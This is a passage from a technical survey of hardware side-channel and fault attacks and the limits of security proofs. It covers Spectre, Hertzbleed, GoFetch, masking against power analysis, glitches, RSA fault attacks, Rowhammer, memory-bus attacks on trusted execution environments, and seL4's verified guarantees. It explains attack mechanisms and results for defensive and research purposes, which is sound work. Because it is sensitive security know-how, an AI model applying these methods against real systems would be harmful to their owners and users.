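Kocher and colleagues confirmed the weakness on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips. They also wrote a JavaScript program that could read the memory of the browser process running it. They write that the weakness violates assumptions behind defences such as the separation of processes by operating systems and earlier protections against cache attacks.

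### Hertzbleed: cycles of different lengths

If a program takes *n* cycles on a processor running at frequency *f*, its running time is *n*/*f*. Constant-time programming aims to keep *n* independent of secrets. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that *f* can also depend on secrets.

Modern processors lower their frequency when they would otherwise exceed a power or temperature limit. Power consumption depends on the data, including how many bits are 1 and how many change from one value to the next. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the same instructions on numbers with 16, 32 or 48 bits set to 1. The processor alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz, and it spent more time at the lower frequency when more bits were 1. Attackers had long used power consumption to extract keys, but they needed a probe or access to the processor's power readings. Wang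 and colleagues' Hertzbleed attack can instead extract keys by timing a computer's responses over a network.

The effect is hard to exploit because the frequency responds to total power use over millions of cycles. Wang and colleagues amplified it in SIKE, the scheme that Castryck and Decru broke mathematically the same summer. For specially constructed messages, a single key bit determined whether the calculation got stuck at zero. Long runs of zeros used less power, so the processor ran faster and answered sooner. The attack recovered complete keys from Cloudflare's constant-time implementation in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89 hours.

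The constant-time model's assumption that some instructions take the same time whatever their operands is false here. Correcting it fully would mean treating the operands of every instruction as leaked, and then no program that computes with a secret would pass. Cloudflare and Microsoft instead made their libraries reject the special messages, which slowed this part of the key exchange by 5 and 11 percent respectively. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel and AMD did not plan to change the processors' internal software. Switching off the higher frequencies stops the leak in most cases but slows the processor considerably. The researchers reported in 2023 that Hertzbleed also affected constant-time implementations of ECDSA signatures and Classic McEliece, a post-quantum encryption scheme.

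### GoFetch: data treated as addresses

A prefetcher is a part of the processor that loads data into the cache before a program asks for it. Most prefetchers predict the next address from earlier ones. The prefetcher in some Apple processors also examines the data itself. If a value looks like a memory address, it may load whatever is stored there.

Programmers who write constant-time code avoid using secrets as addresses. In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues showed in *GoFetch* that this was not enough, because the prefetcher could use a secret value as an address even if the program never did. They chose inputs for which an intermediate value looked like an address only if they had guessed some bits of the key correctly. They could then tell from the cache whether the prefetcher had reacted. On Apple's M1, they extracted keys from widely used implementations of Diffie–Hellman and RSA and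 from the post-quantum schemes Kyber and Dilithium.

The prefetcher's memory accesses are another *missing behaviour*, since the model includes only the accesses that the program makes. An earlier project, Augury, had discovered the prefetcher but described the conditions that trigger it too narrowly, so real constant-time code seemed safe from attacks that use it.

If the leakage model included the prefetcher, any value a program loads may leak, so programs could no longer safely load a key from memory. Switching the prefetcher off while handling secrets is more practical. According to the *GoFetch* website, a setting called data-independent timing does this on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2. A developer found another setting for those two in April 2024, but macOS did not support it at the time. Intel's Raptor Lake processors have a similar prefetcher, but its stricter trigger conditions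 protected them from these attacks.

### Speculative constant-time

Leaks caused by speculation are easier to add to the model, because many programs can still satisfy the resulting definition. The leakage trace has to include what the processor leaks on wrongly predicted paths as well as on the correct one. A program is speculatively constant-time if runs that differ only in secrets produce the same trace.

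*AMuLeT* (2025) divides such a model into two parts, what each instruction leaks and how the processor speculates. Its model CT-SEQ covers cache leaks without speculation, and CT-COND adds branch prediction. A tool can imitate branch prediction by temporarily taking the wrong path at every branch. The program with the table passes under CT-SEQ but fails under CT-COND, because its trace then includes an address computed from the secret.

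A program that passes under CT-COND may still be vulnerable to some forms of Spectre. For example, processors also predict the targets of indirect jumps, and Kocher and colleagues exploited those predictions too. Several tools now check programs for speculative leaks, but Reineke notes that those based on symbolic execution, which follows many possible inputs at once, do not scale well to large programs.

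### Contracts between hardware and software

In all three attacks, programmers had to guess what the processor leaked. In 2018, Kocher and colleagues called for the instruction set architecture (the specification of a processor's instructions) to specify what processors may leak. Hardware–software leakage contracts provide such a specification, and Reineke gives a formal account of them.

A contract assigns each run a trace of what may leak. Let *C*(*s*) be this trace for a run that starts in state *s*, which includes the program and its data. Let *A*(*s*, *u*) be what the attacker observes if the caches and predictors start in state *u*. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all *s*, *s*′ and *u*,

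*C*(*s*) = *C*(*s*′) ⇒ *A*(*s*, *u*) = *A*(*s*′, *u*)

The contract is therefore an upper bound on leakage, since an attacker cannot distinguish two runs with the same contract trace. The programmer must prove that runs that differ only in secrets have the same contract trace. The attacker then cannot distinguish those runs, and the programmer does not need to know how the processor works inside.

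Reineke's example is a processor that divides in 32 cycles, or in one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. Three contracts for it compare as follows:

| What the contract says division leaks | Does the processor satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The divisor | Yes, although the attacker learns less than this |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes, and this matches what the attacker learns |
| The number being divided | No: divisors of 0 and 42 give the same trace but take 1 and 32 cycles |

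A contract that allows more leakage gives hardware designers more freedom, but fewer programs are secure under it.

The guarantee also depends on *A*. If the modelled attacker sees what happens in each cycle but not how long the cycle lasts, the theorem does not cover Hertzbleed.

Researchers have proved that several small open-source processors satisfy contracts, including one simple design that executes instructions out of order. The proof methods do not yet scale to complex commercial processors, whose designs are also usually secret. ARM and Intel offer modes in which the timing of certain instructions does not depend on their data. But Reineke points out that these guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and that nobody has yet expressed them precisely as contracts.

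### Testing real processors against contracts

Without a proof, researchers can search for contract violations. They generate random programs, use a simple model to compute the contract traces, and look for two inputs that produce the same trace but different measurements on the processor. Such a pair shows that the processor violates the contract. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies the idea to open-source designs before they are manufactured.

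Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, tested whether processors keep separate programs apart. Their contract allowed the attacker to learn the victim's memory addresses and jumps but none of its other data. On three Intel and three AMD processors, they ran almost 30 million programs and took more than 20 billion measurements, which required 88 machine-days. They found all six known leaks that their set-up could reveal and four new ones:

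| New leak | Processors | Response or likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| One virtual machine (a simulated computer on a shared server) can read data that another has recently used | AMD Zen 4 | Potentially serious; AMD published mitigations |
| An ordinary program can read values that the operating system's kernel has recently stored | AMD Zen 4 | Moderate to serious; AMD published mitigations |
| An ordinary program can read a protected register that usually holds the processor's number | Three Intel models and AMD Zen 1 | Probably low; AMD plans no fix |
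| An ordinary program can read protected configuration data | AMD Zen 2 and Zen 4 | Probably low; AMD plans no fix |

The last two contradict AMD's statement that its processors did not have this type of leak. Random noise can look like a violation, so the tool repeated suspicious measurements up to 320 times and compared their statistical distributions, which left only two false alarms. The tool can also test fixes, and it showed that a patch once proposed for Linux did not stop a leak involving division. That patch had nearly been adopted, but reviewers had already replaced it.

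In *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues (2026) derive a contract from measurements instead of testing a given one. Their tool, MALCOS, starts with an empty contract, searches for a violation, adds a rule that accounts for it and repeats. It also uses pairs of runs that look the same to the attacker, so that the new rule does not declare more leakage than necessary.

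MALCOS ran 260 million test executions in about 20 hours on each of four Intel processors. The resulting contracts covered four sources of leakage: memory addresses, branches, the counters of repeated instructions and division by zero. On two ARM processors, where only memory instructions were tested, the contracts listed the cache block a program accessed as leaked, but not the position within it. On simulated targets with known leaks, MALCOS found every kind of leak, though in one case its contract included more leakage than there was.

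A contract learned from tests is reliable only for leaks that appeared in those tests. One of the Intel processors was a Raptor Lake, the generation in which the GoFetch researchers found a prefetcher that examines data. None of the four sources accounts for that prefetcher, perhaps because the random programs never triggered it. The tests by Oleksenko and colleagues have the same limit, so a processor that passes them may still violate the contract.

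### Graded leakage in the Dolev–Yao model

Side channels often reveal a secret gradually, as in the tag comparison, whereas the Dolev–Yao attacker either knows a term or does not. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (Moran, 2026) instead represents the attacker's knowledge as a degree between 0 and 1. Each observation rules out some of the possible values of a secret. Halving the number of candidates gives the attacker one bit of information, and he can use the secret once his remaining uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold.

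Moran applied this to Lowe's repaired version of Needham–Schroeder. Without leakage, the tool explored 127,742 states and found no authentication failure. With leakage, two observations narrowed down *B*'s nonce enough for the attacker to forge the last message, and *B* accepted a session that *A* had not completed. Several older shared-key protocols also failed only with leakage.

The formal definitions count a secret as known when its degree reaches the threshold, but their rule for adding an observation multiplies the degree by a number no greater than 1, so an observation can never raise the degree. The program avoids this by tracking the attacker's remaining uncertainty instead.

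The failures are unsurprising because the repaired protocol relies on the nonce staying secret, so a simple rule that reveals the nonce would also break it. The graded model could also estimate how much leakage a protocol tolerates. But experts currently choose the threshold and the amount each observation reveals. Moran suggests that applying the method to real devices may require deriving these figures from hardware measurements.

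## Physical access: power measurements, faults and memory probes

An attacker can time a program without touching the machine. One who holds a smart card can also measure the power it draws, disturb it during a calculation or place a needle on one of its wires, and a technician in a data centre can attach hardware to a server. Attackers have recovered secrets from power lines, radio emissions and even the sounds of old rotor cipher machines. Nobody can list everything a physical attacker might measure, so the main models for such attackers limit how much they learn, whatever the channel.

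### Reading a few wires

*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) describes an attacker who can read up to *t* wires of a circuit in each clock cycle. He may move his probes between cycles but not within one. The circuit is secure if someone who sees only its inputs and outputs could simulate everything the probes show. The limit *t* is necessary because, in general, no circuit can keep a secret from an attacker who reads every wire. It also reflects the cost of an attack, since a probing station with five needles costs considerably more than a station with one.

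The defence is called masking. To store a secret bit *b* as three shares, the device picks two random bits *b*₁ and *b*₂ and computes *b*₃ = *b* ⊕ *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂. The exclusive-or of all three shares is then *b*:

| Secret bit | Possible shares *b*₁*b*₂*b*₃, all equally likely |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

For any two of the three positions, each row contains the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 once apiece. An attacker who probes two positions therefore sees each pair with the same probability whether *b* is 0 or 1. He learns nothing about *b* unless he also probes the third position, which reveals it.

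The device also has to compute with the shares without ever putting them together. Exclusive-or is easy, because the circuit can combine two masked bits share by share. AND is harder. If *a* and *b* each have three shares, *a* AND *b* is the exclusive-or of all nine products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ. A circuit that added up the products in the obvious order would at some point hold

*a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₃ = *a*₁*b*

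on a single wire. This value is always 0 if *b* is 0, but it is 1 half the time if *b* is 1, so one probe leaks information about *b*. Ishai and colleagues' circuit mixes fresh random bits into the products before adding them up, in such a way that the random bits cancel at the end. The circuit grows roughly with the square of *t*.

Their proof uses 2*t* + 1 shares, so three shares protect a whole computation against only one probe, although they protect a stored bit against two. Later versions need only *t* + 1 shares, but designers must be careful when connecting masked components. If a circuit repeatedly adds 0 to a masked bit, the same three shares appear in one component after another, and an attacker with one probe in each can collect all three. Designers can prevent this by refreshing the shares, which means replacing them with new random shares of the same bit.

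### Measuring everything, but badly

Someone who measures a chip's power consumption gets noisy information about all the values it processes, rather than the exact values of a few. Chari and colleagues analysed this in 1999 for shares stored in memory, and in 2013 Prouff and Rivain extended the analysis to a complete cipher in *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*. In their noisy leakage model, every small step of the computation leaks a noisy function of its inputs. They measure the noise by the bias, which is the average distance between what the attacker believes about a value before and after his measurement.

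For a single bit, a simple measure of bias is the probability of guessing correctly minus the probability of guessing wrongly. Suppose one measurement lets the attacker guess a share correctly 55 percent of the time, a bias of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. To find the secret bit, he guesses all three shares and combines the guesses. The result is right if he made no mistakes or exactly two, which happens with probability

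0.55³ + 3 × 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.5005

With three shares, the attacker's bias drops from 0.1 to 0.5005 − 0.4995 = 0.001, which is 0.1³. He cannot improve his guess about a share by measuring again, because the device picks new shares for every run, so he has to collect many weak guesses about the secret bit and take the majority. The number of measurements he needs grows as 1 divided by the square of the bias, so it rises from about 100 to about a million. Each further share multiplies that number by 100, while the device's work grows only with the square of the number of shares.

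This works only if the measurements are noisy to begin with:

| Shares | Measurements if the bias per share is 0.1 | Measurements if the bias per share is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 6 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 4 |

The right-hand column is close to what happens on some cheap processors. In *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, Bronchain and Standaert (2021) attacked masked versions of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. On an ARM Cortex-M0, they recovered the full key from a version with six shares using fewer than ten measurements, followed by a search through 2³² candidates. A slightly noisier Cortex-M3 with five shares took 1,000 measurements and a search of 2⁴⁴. They estimated that this chip would need 14 shares to withstand a billion measurements. They deliberately assumed a strong attacker,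 who could first study the device while knowing the random numbers it used. But the attacks worked because the chips produced too little noise, and they did not need any flaw in the masking.

### A theorem that connects the two models

Probing proofs are much easier to write than proofs about noise, but a power measurement looks nothing like a probe. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, in *Unifying Leakage Models*, proved in 2014 that security against probes implies security against noisy measurements if there is enough noise. The argument has three steps:

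1. Replace each noisy measurement with a lottery in which the attacker learns the exact value with a small probability ε and otherwise learns nothing. From the outcome of the lottery he can always produce something with the same distribution as the noisy measurement, so the lottery is at least as useful to him.
2. In a circuit with ℓ wires, he wins about εℓ times. Since the noise on different wires is independent, the chance that he wins twice as often is at most *e*^(−εℓ/3).
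3. Except in that unlikely case, he knows no more than an attacker with 2εℓ exact probes, and the probing proof already covers that attacker.

This removed two limitations of Prouff and Rivain's proof. Their device needed a component that refreshed shares without leaking anything, and their attacker could not choose the messages the device encrypted.

However, the bound is very loose. For a circuit with *G* gates and *d* shares, the theorem allows the attacker an advantage of up to *G* · *e*^(−*d*/12). Ishai and colleagues put a typical cipher at 1,000 to 10,000 gates. With 10,000 gates, the designer would need 277 shares to get the advantage below one in a million. The theorem would also require that a measurement shift the attacker's probabilities for a bit by no more than about 0.00006 on average, whereas the shift in the 55 percent example is 0.05. Duc and colleagues acknowledge that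 their result gives no meaningful bound for two, three or four shares. The result justifies using probing proofs as a design method, but it cannot be used to certify a particular smart card.

Masure and Standaert, in *Prouff & Rivain’s Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited*, later obtained bounds that are meaningful for a reasonable number of shares and amount of noise, but they had to bring back the component that refreshes shares without leaking, which they call unrealistic. Other researchers found two errors in the version published in 2023. Masure and Standaert corrected one theorem and removed a section that they could not repair.

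### Glitches

All these proofs assume that each measurement depends on only one share, or at least that the circuit produces no values except those in its description. Real circuits violate this within every clock cycle. Signals take different times to travel along different wires, so a gate may receive one input before the other, switch to a wrong value, and switch again when the second input arrives. These temporary values are called glitches. In the AND circuit above, if the random bits arrive late, a wire may briefly carry *a*₁*b*, the value those bits were supposed to hide.

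Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005), in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates*, pointed out that existing work on masked gates assumed a gate switches at most once per cycle. Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald, in *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, then built a chip to test what happens when gates switch more than once. The chip contained one unmasked version of AES and two masked ones. One of the masking schemes, which the three researchers had helped to develop, had a security proof. In their simulation of the unmasked circuit, a single input change made the output of one component run through about ten wrong values in just over two nanoseconds.

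They first attacked the values that the chip stored at the end of each round, and then the gates that computed them. The table gives the number of power measurements they needed:

| Version of AES | Attack on stored values | Attack on the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 120,000 | 25,000 |
| Masked, with a security proof | Failed with 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Masked, older scheme | Failed with 1,000,000 | 130,000 |

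Masking protected the stored values, as the theory predicts, but the proved scheme was hardly better than no masking against the attack on the gates. When Mangard and colleagues simulated the same circuit without delays, so that no glitches could occur, its activity no longer depended on the secret data. The proof was therefore correct for the algorithm, and the glitches were a *missing behaviour*. However, the attack required a detailed simulation of the chip's layout, which an outsider would not usually have.

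Faust, Grosso and colleagues, in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults*, added glitches and two other effects to the probing model in 2018 by making each probe more powerful:

| Physical effect | What one probe reveals |
|---|---|
| Glitches | A probe on the output of a block of gates reveals all the inputs of that block |
| Transitions, which leak when a new value overwrites an old one | A probe on a memory cell reveals two successive values |
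| Coupling between neighbouring wires | A probe on a wire also reveals *c* adjacent wires |

If each block handles at most *f* shares of the same secret, one probe in this robust probing model reveals at most as much as 2*f*(*c* + 1) ordinary probes. With *f* = 2 and no coupling, protection against a single probe could take five shares instead of two, and coupling with one neighbour would raise that to nine. A careful layout needs fewer shares. Registers (small memories that pass on a value only at the next clock tick) stop glitches from spreading, and Faust and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of the 2003 multiplication is robust against glitches if it takes two cycles. Coupling is the most speculative part of the model, because *c* is hard to determine on a real chip and nobody had fully demonstrated an attack that exploits coupling.

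*Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* examined four families of existing masking schemes designed to cope with glitches, none of which had a proof for an arbitrary number of shares. Some had flaws that appeared only as the number of shares grew, so adding shares did not give the expected protection.

### One wrong calculation

An attacker holding a device can also make it miscalculate, for instance by briefly lowering its supply voltage. In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single error can expose an RSA key. Many devices speed up RSA signatures by doing the calculation twice with smaller numbers, once modulo each of the secret primes *p* and *q*, then combining the results. If an error affects only the calculation modulo *p*, the faulty signature *s*′ still agrees with the correct signature *s* modulo *q*. The difference *s*′ − *s* is therefore a multiple of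 *q* but not of *p*, so its greatest common divisor with the public number *N* = *pq* is *q*.

As an example with tiny primes, let *p* = 5, *q* = 11, *N* = 55 and *e* = 3, and let the hash of the message be 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. It is 3 modulo 5 and 7 modulo 11. If a fault turns the 3 into a 4, the device outputs 29, which is 4 modulo 5 and 7 modulo 11. The difference is 29 − 18 = 11, which is the secret prime *q*. Arjen Lenstra soon observed that an attacker who knows the message doesn't need the correct signature.

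Faults in the device's computation do not invalidate the proof that RSA signatures are unforgeable, because the challenger in the security game always computes correctly. Devices are usually protected by having them check each signature before releasing it, which adds little computation because checking is much faster than signing.

A check of this kind stops one attack on one algorithm. In *Private Circuits II* (2006), Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues sought a general defence and gave the first constructions that keep a circuit's internal secrets from an attacker who can change the values of wires anywhere in the circuit. Earlier work had assumed that some part of the hardware was completely safe from tampering. The goal is secrecy, so an attacker may still be able to stop the device from working.

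### Rowhammer: physical faults from software

Fault attacks can work without physical access to the device. One example is Rowhammer, which Murray and van Oorschot used to illustrate the limits of proofs. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that rapidly and repeatedly accessing the same rows can drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows until bits flip. They observed such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

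The program that causes the flips only reads memory it is allowed to read. In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google used these flips to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary program. A year later, Kaveh Razavi and colleagues attacked one virtual machine from another on the same server. They flipped a bit in an RSA public key that the victim used to decide who could log in. The altered number was no longer the product of two large primes and was easy to factor, so they could compute a matching private key and log in. Memory manufacturers have since added countermeasures, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

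An attacker model that excludes physical access can still fail because of a physical fault. Hertzbleed similarly turned power analysis into a remote attack. A proof depends on the hardware behaving as the model assumes while the attacker's software runs, and excluding physical access does not guarantee that.

### Hardware that distrusts its owner

The attacker of a smart card may be the customer who holds it, while a customer who rents a server may fear the server's owner. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to protect a program even from the owner or operator of the machine. Wilke (2025) describes the promise as isolation that "even locks out the infrastructure operator". Intel's SGX protects a part of a program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The processor blocks other software from reading the protected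 memory, and it encrypts everything it writes to the memory chips to stop physical attacks.

Customers cannot inspect the server, so they rely on attestation. The processor uses a secret attestation key to sign a statement about which software it has started and with what protection. Customers check the signature and send confidential data only if the statement is satisfactory. They can trust the statement only if the key has stayed secret.

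Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is weaker than the promise suggests because it uses AES-XTS, a deterministic mode in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory can tell when a value returns and, if it has only a few possibilities, can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data. Deterministic encryption fails the usual security game because the adversary can recognise a message it has already seen encrypted. Designers accept this weakness because fresh nonces for every block of memory would take up space and slow the machine down.

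### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In 2025 two groups of researchers exploited this with an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and the memory and sees or changes the traffic between them:

| Attack | Researchers | What the interposer does | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Redirects memory accesses | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
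| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Only listens | SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Only listens | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory |

The Battering RAM device cost $50, according to SecurityWeek. It stays inactive at first to avoid detection. On Intel machines it can then read and write the contents of enclaves, and on AMD machines it bypasses the firmware changes AMD made after BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could use the device to place a backdoor in a protected virtual machine undetected.

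TEE.fail required less than $1,000 of ordinary electronics, while earlier work had priced such a set-up at around $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that the vendors' systems still rated as trustworthy. It also worked against AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which stops software from reading encrypted memory, because the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

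The vendors did not dispute the results. Intel, AMD and Arm all responded to Battering RAM by saying that physical attacks are outside their products' threat model. Intel (2025) added that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against changed or replayed data if the attacker has physical access, and that it had stated these limits in a 2021 publication. It therefore did not plan to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's position did not change when the TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations.

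Intel recommends a setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that adds an integrity check to the encrypted memory. The check gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. But it can't detect an attacker who only reads the memory traffic without changing it, as in TEE.fail, which affects both generations.

### Rented data centres and confidential AI

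The vendors' exclusion is legitimate as an attacker model, and they published it before the attacks. But it excludes the person many customers want protection from. Cloud providers offer these features as a defence against malicious insiders and anyone else with access to the host system, and a data centre's operator can always open a server. A customer who takes "even from the operator" literally is relying on a *missing power*, although the vendors left that power out on purpose.

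AI companies and their users have particular reasons to want the stronger promise, because a developer that runs a model on somebody else's servers has to put the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) there, and users send the model private documents. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia shipped its first graphics processor with confidential computing in 2023, and Google announced a cloud service combining such processors with protected machines in May 2025. These systems also depend on the processor's attestation. The researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker with keys extracted by TEE.fail can run AI workloads without any TEE protection while the customer's checks still succeed.

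The attacker doesn't need physical access to the server that handles the customer's data. He can buy a genuine machine, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to vouch for an unprotected computer. A customer who accepts any genuine processor would then send secrets to him. Guards and cameras at a reputable data centre make it hard to install an interposer there, but they don't prevent this attack.

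Intel's advice partly addresses this problem. Platform owners can identify the certificates they hold to show which processors they control, and customers can refuse all other machines, which excludes an impostor using his own processor. Customers must still trust the data centre's owner to keep interposers out. The TEE therefore no longer protects against an owner who is willing to tamper with the hardware, though it still protects against other tenants, remote intruders and administrators who work only through software.

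## Assumptions behind verified operating systems and servers

Customers who rent part of a server also rely on its operating-system kernel, the program that has full control of the hardware and controls what every other program can access. If the kernel has a flaw, one customer's program might read or overwrite another's. Researchers have proved for a few kernels that the code itself keeps programs apart. These proofs cover thousands of lines of code, but they depend on the processor, the attached devices and the code that starts the machine working correctly.

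### Proving noninterference step by step

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference and, in a follow-up paper that Barthe describes, the unwinding technique for proving it. Suppose, as a small example, that a kernel runs two processes (running programs): *H*, which holds a secret, and *L*, which belongs to the attacker. They take turns in a fixed order, and each has its own memory. Two states look alike to *L* (*s* ~ *t*) if *L*'s memory has the same contents in both. The two unwinding lemmas then become these checks:

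1. When *L* takes a step, its new memory depends only on its old memory. If two states looked alike before the step, they still do afterwards.
2. When *H* takes a step, *L*'s memory stays the same, so the new state looks like the old one.

Two runs that differ only in *H*'s secret therefore look alike to *L* throughout.

The checks fail if the kernel allocates memory from a shared pool. *H* can signal a 1 by taking all the free memory and a 0 by taking none, and *L* then requests some and sees whether the request succeeds. The first check fails because the answer *L* receives depends on the pool, which ~ ignores. If ~ counts the pool as visible to *L*, the first check passes, but the second fails because *H*'s request changes the pool. No definition of ~ can make the proof work while the leak exists, so the kernel has to be changed, for instance to give each process its own pool.

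The fixed order of turns matters too, because *L* might notice if *H* could end its turn early. The information-flow proof for the seL4 kernel therefore long required a single schedule, compiled into the kernel, that gave each isolated group of programs the same amount of time for as long as the system ran. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, has since verified a more flexible design. For example, a system can now use long time slices while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards.

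Most systems also need some information to flow. *H* might be allowed to pass data to an encryption program, which can send the encrypted data to the network, even though *H* is not allowed to send data there directly. seL4's theorem proves a form of intransitive noninterference, which permits flows only along listed channels like these.

### What researchers have proved about seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the most basic work and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary processes. Its developers finished the first proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, which calls seL4 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of its code.

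That proof established functional correctness, meaning the C code behaves only as a precise specification allows. This rules out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Later proofs added security properties. Every process holds capabilities, which are kernel-managed tokens that authorise particular operations on particular objects. Integrity means a process cannot change memory without a capability to write to it, and the kernel will not do so on its behalf, as *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) explains. Confinement of authority means processes cannot gain capabilities beyond those the security policy permits. Confidentiality concerns how information flows.

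A proof about C code still depends on the compiler. Heiser (2026) points out that the compiler used for seL4 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, probably contains bugs, and may interpret ambiguous parts of the C language differently from the proofs. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code.

The meaning of "seL4 is verified" therefore depends on the machine. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and Proofcraft's later results. A dash means that none of these sources lists a completed proof.

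| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit ARM | Yes | Yes | Yes (August 2026) | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time extensions | Yes (June 2026) | – | – | – |
| 32-bit ARM, hosting virtual machines | Yes | – | – | – |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except an optimised path for common messages | – | – | – |

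Most servers use x86 processors, for which seL4 has no isolation theorem. Its virtual-machine features on x86 have no proof at all, and they recently had a critical flaw that let a malicious virtual machine, working with the program that manages it, run its own code inside the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced the fix.

### What the proofs take for granted

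The seL4 project publishes its assumptions. The main ones, apart from timing, are these:

| Assumption | What it covers |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in a consistent state | About 1,200 lines |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Includes the absence of tampering and of extreme operating conditions |
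| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Operations that the model represents only abstractly |
| Devices do not misuse direct access to memory | Network cards, disks and similar hardware |
| The proof checker is sound | The software that checks the proofs |

Rowhammer and the memory-bus attacks violate the hardware assumption. The assumption about devices restricts what people can build even when nobody attacks. Many devices write to memory directly, bypassing the processor and its memory protection, so a faulty driver could make a network card overwrite the kernel. The slides published with the information-flow proof (NICTA, 2013) list direct memory access as disabled and exclude the delivery of device interrupts. Many machines have a unit that limits which memory a device can reach, but none of the verified configurations takes it into account. Developers who want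 the theorem to apply must either do without devices that access memory directly or verify their drivers.

In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation fixed two flaws that affected verified configurations. On 32-bit ARM, a process with enough authority over memory could crash the kernel by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped. This flaw had been present in every earlier version. The functional-correctness theorem rules out crashes, but its proof had assumed that cache operations work. The two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give their components the authority needed to trigger the crash. The second flaw was in switching between virtual machines on ARM, where one machine could corrupt another's register value. The proof had also assumed that this switching works, so both flaws are cases of *false assumptions*.

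A recent case shows that even the proof checker can fail. The seL4 proofs use Isabelle/HOL, which relies on a small core to check every step. Lean, a different checker, also has a small core. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, that Lean accepted because of a bug in its core. The disproof also passed a slightly outdated version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug in that version. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. The seL4 project considers such an error in Isabelle unlikely and advises readers to worry about the other assumptions first.

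### Speculative execution and time protection

All of the seL4 theorems still hold despite Spectre. Functional correctness and integrity are unaffected because the attack does not write to protected memory or make the kernel depart from its specification, and the confidentiality theorem excluded timing from the start. But users who wanted one process's secrets kept from another did not get that protection, since Spectre can leak them. Excluding timing turned out to matter more than it had seemed to, because a victim could now leak data that its program was never meant to use.

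Time protection is an attempt to close this gap. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes a Trojan process *T* that signals to a spy process *S* by changing how long *S*'s work takes. Ge and colleagues, who proposed time protection for seL4, found that the kernel has to either divide each hidden part of the processor's state, so that *T* and *S* never share it, or reset that part before switching between them.

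The kernel can divide large caches by giving *T* and *S* memory addresses that belong to different parts of the cache, because each address belongs to a fixed part. It cannot divide the small caches and branch predictors inside a processor core, so it has to flush them. Flushing alone is not enough, because its duration may depend on what *T* did. If a switch takes between 20 and 80 microseconds, the kernel must always wait until 80 microseconds have passed before it starts *S*.

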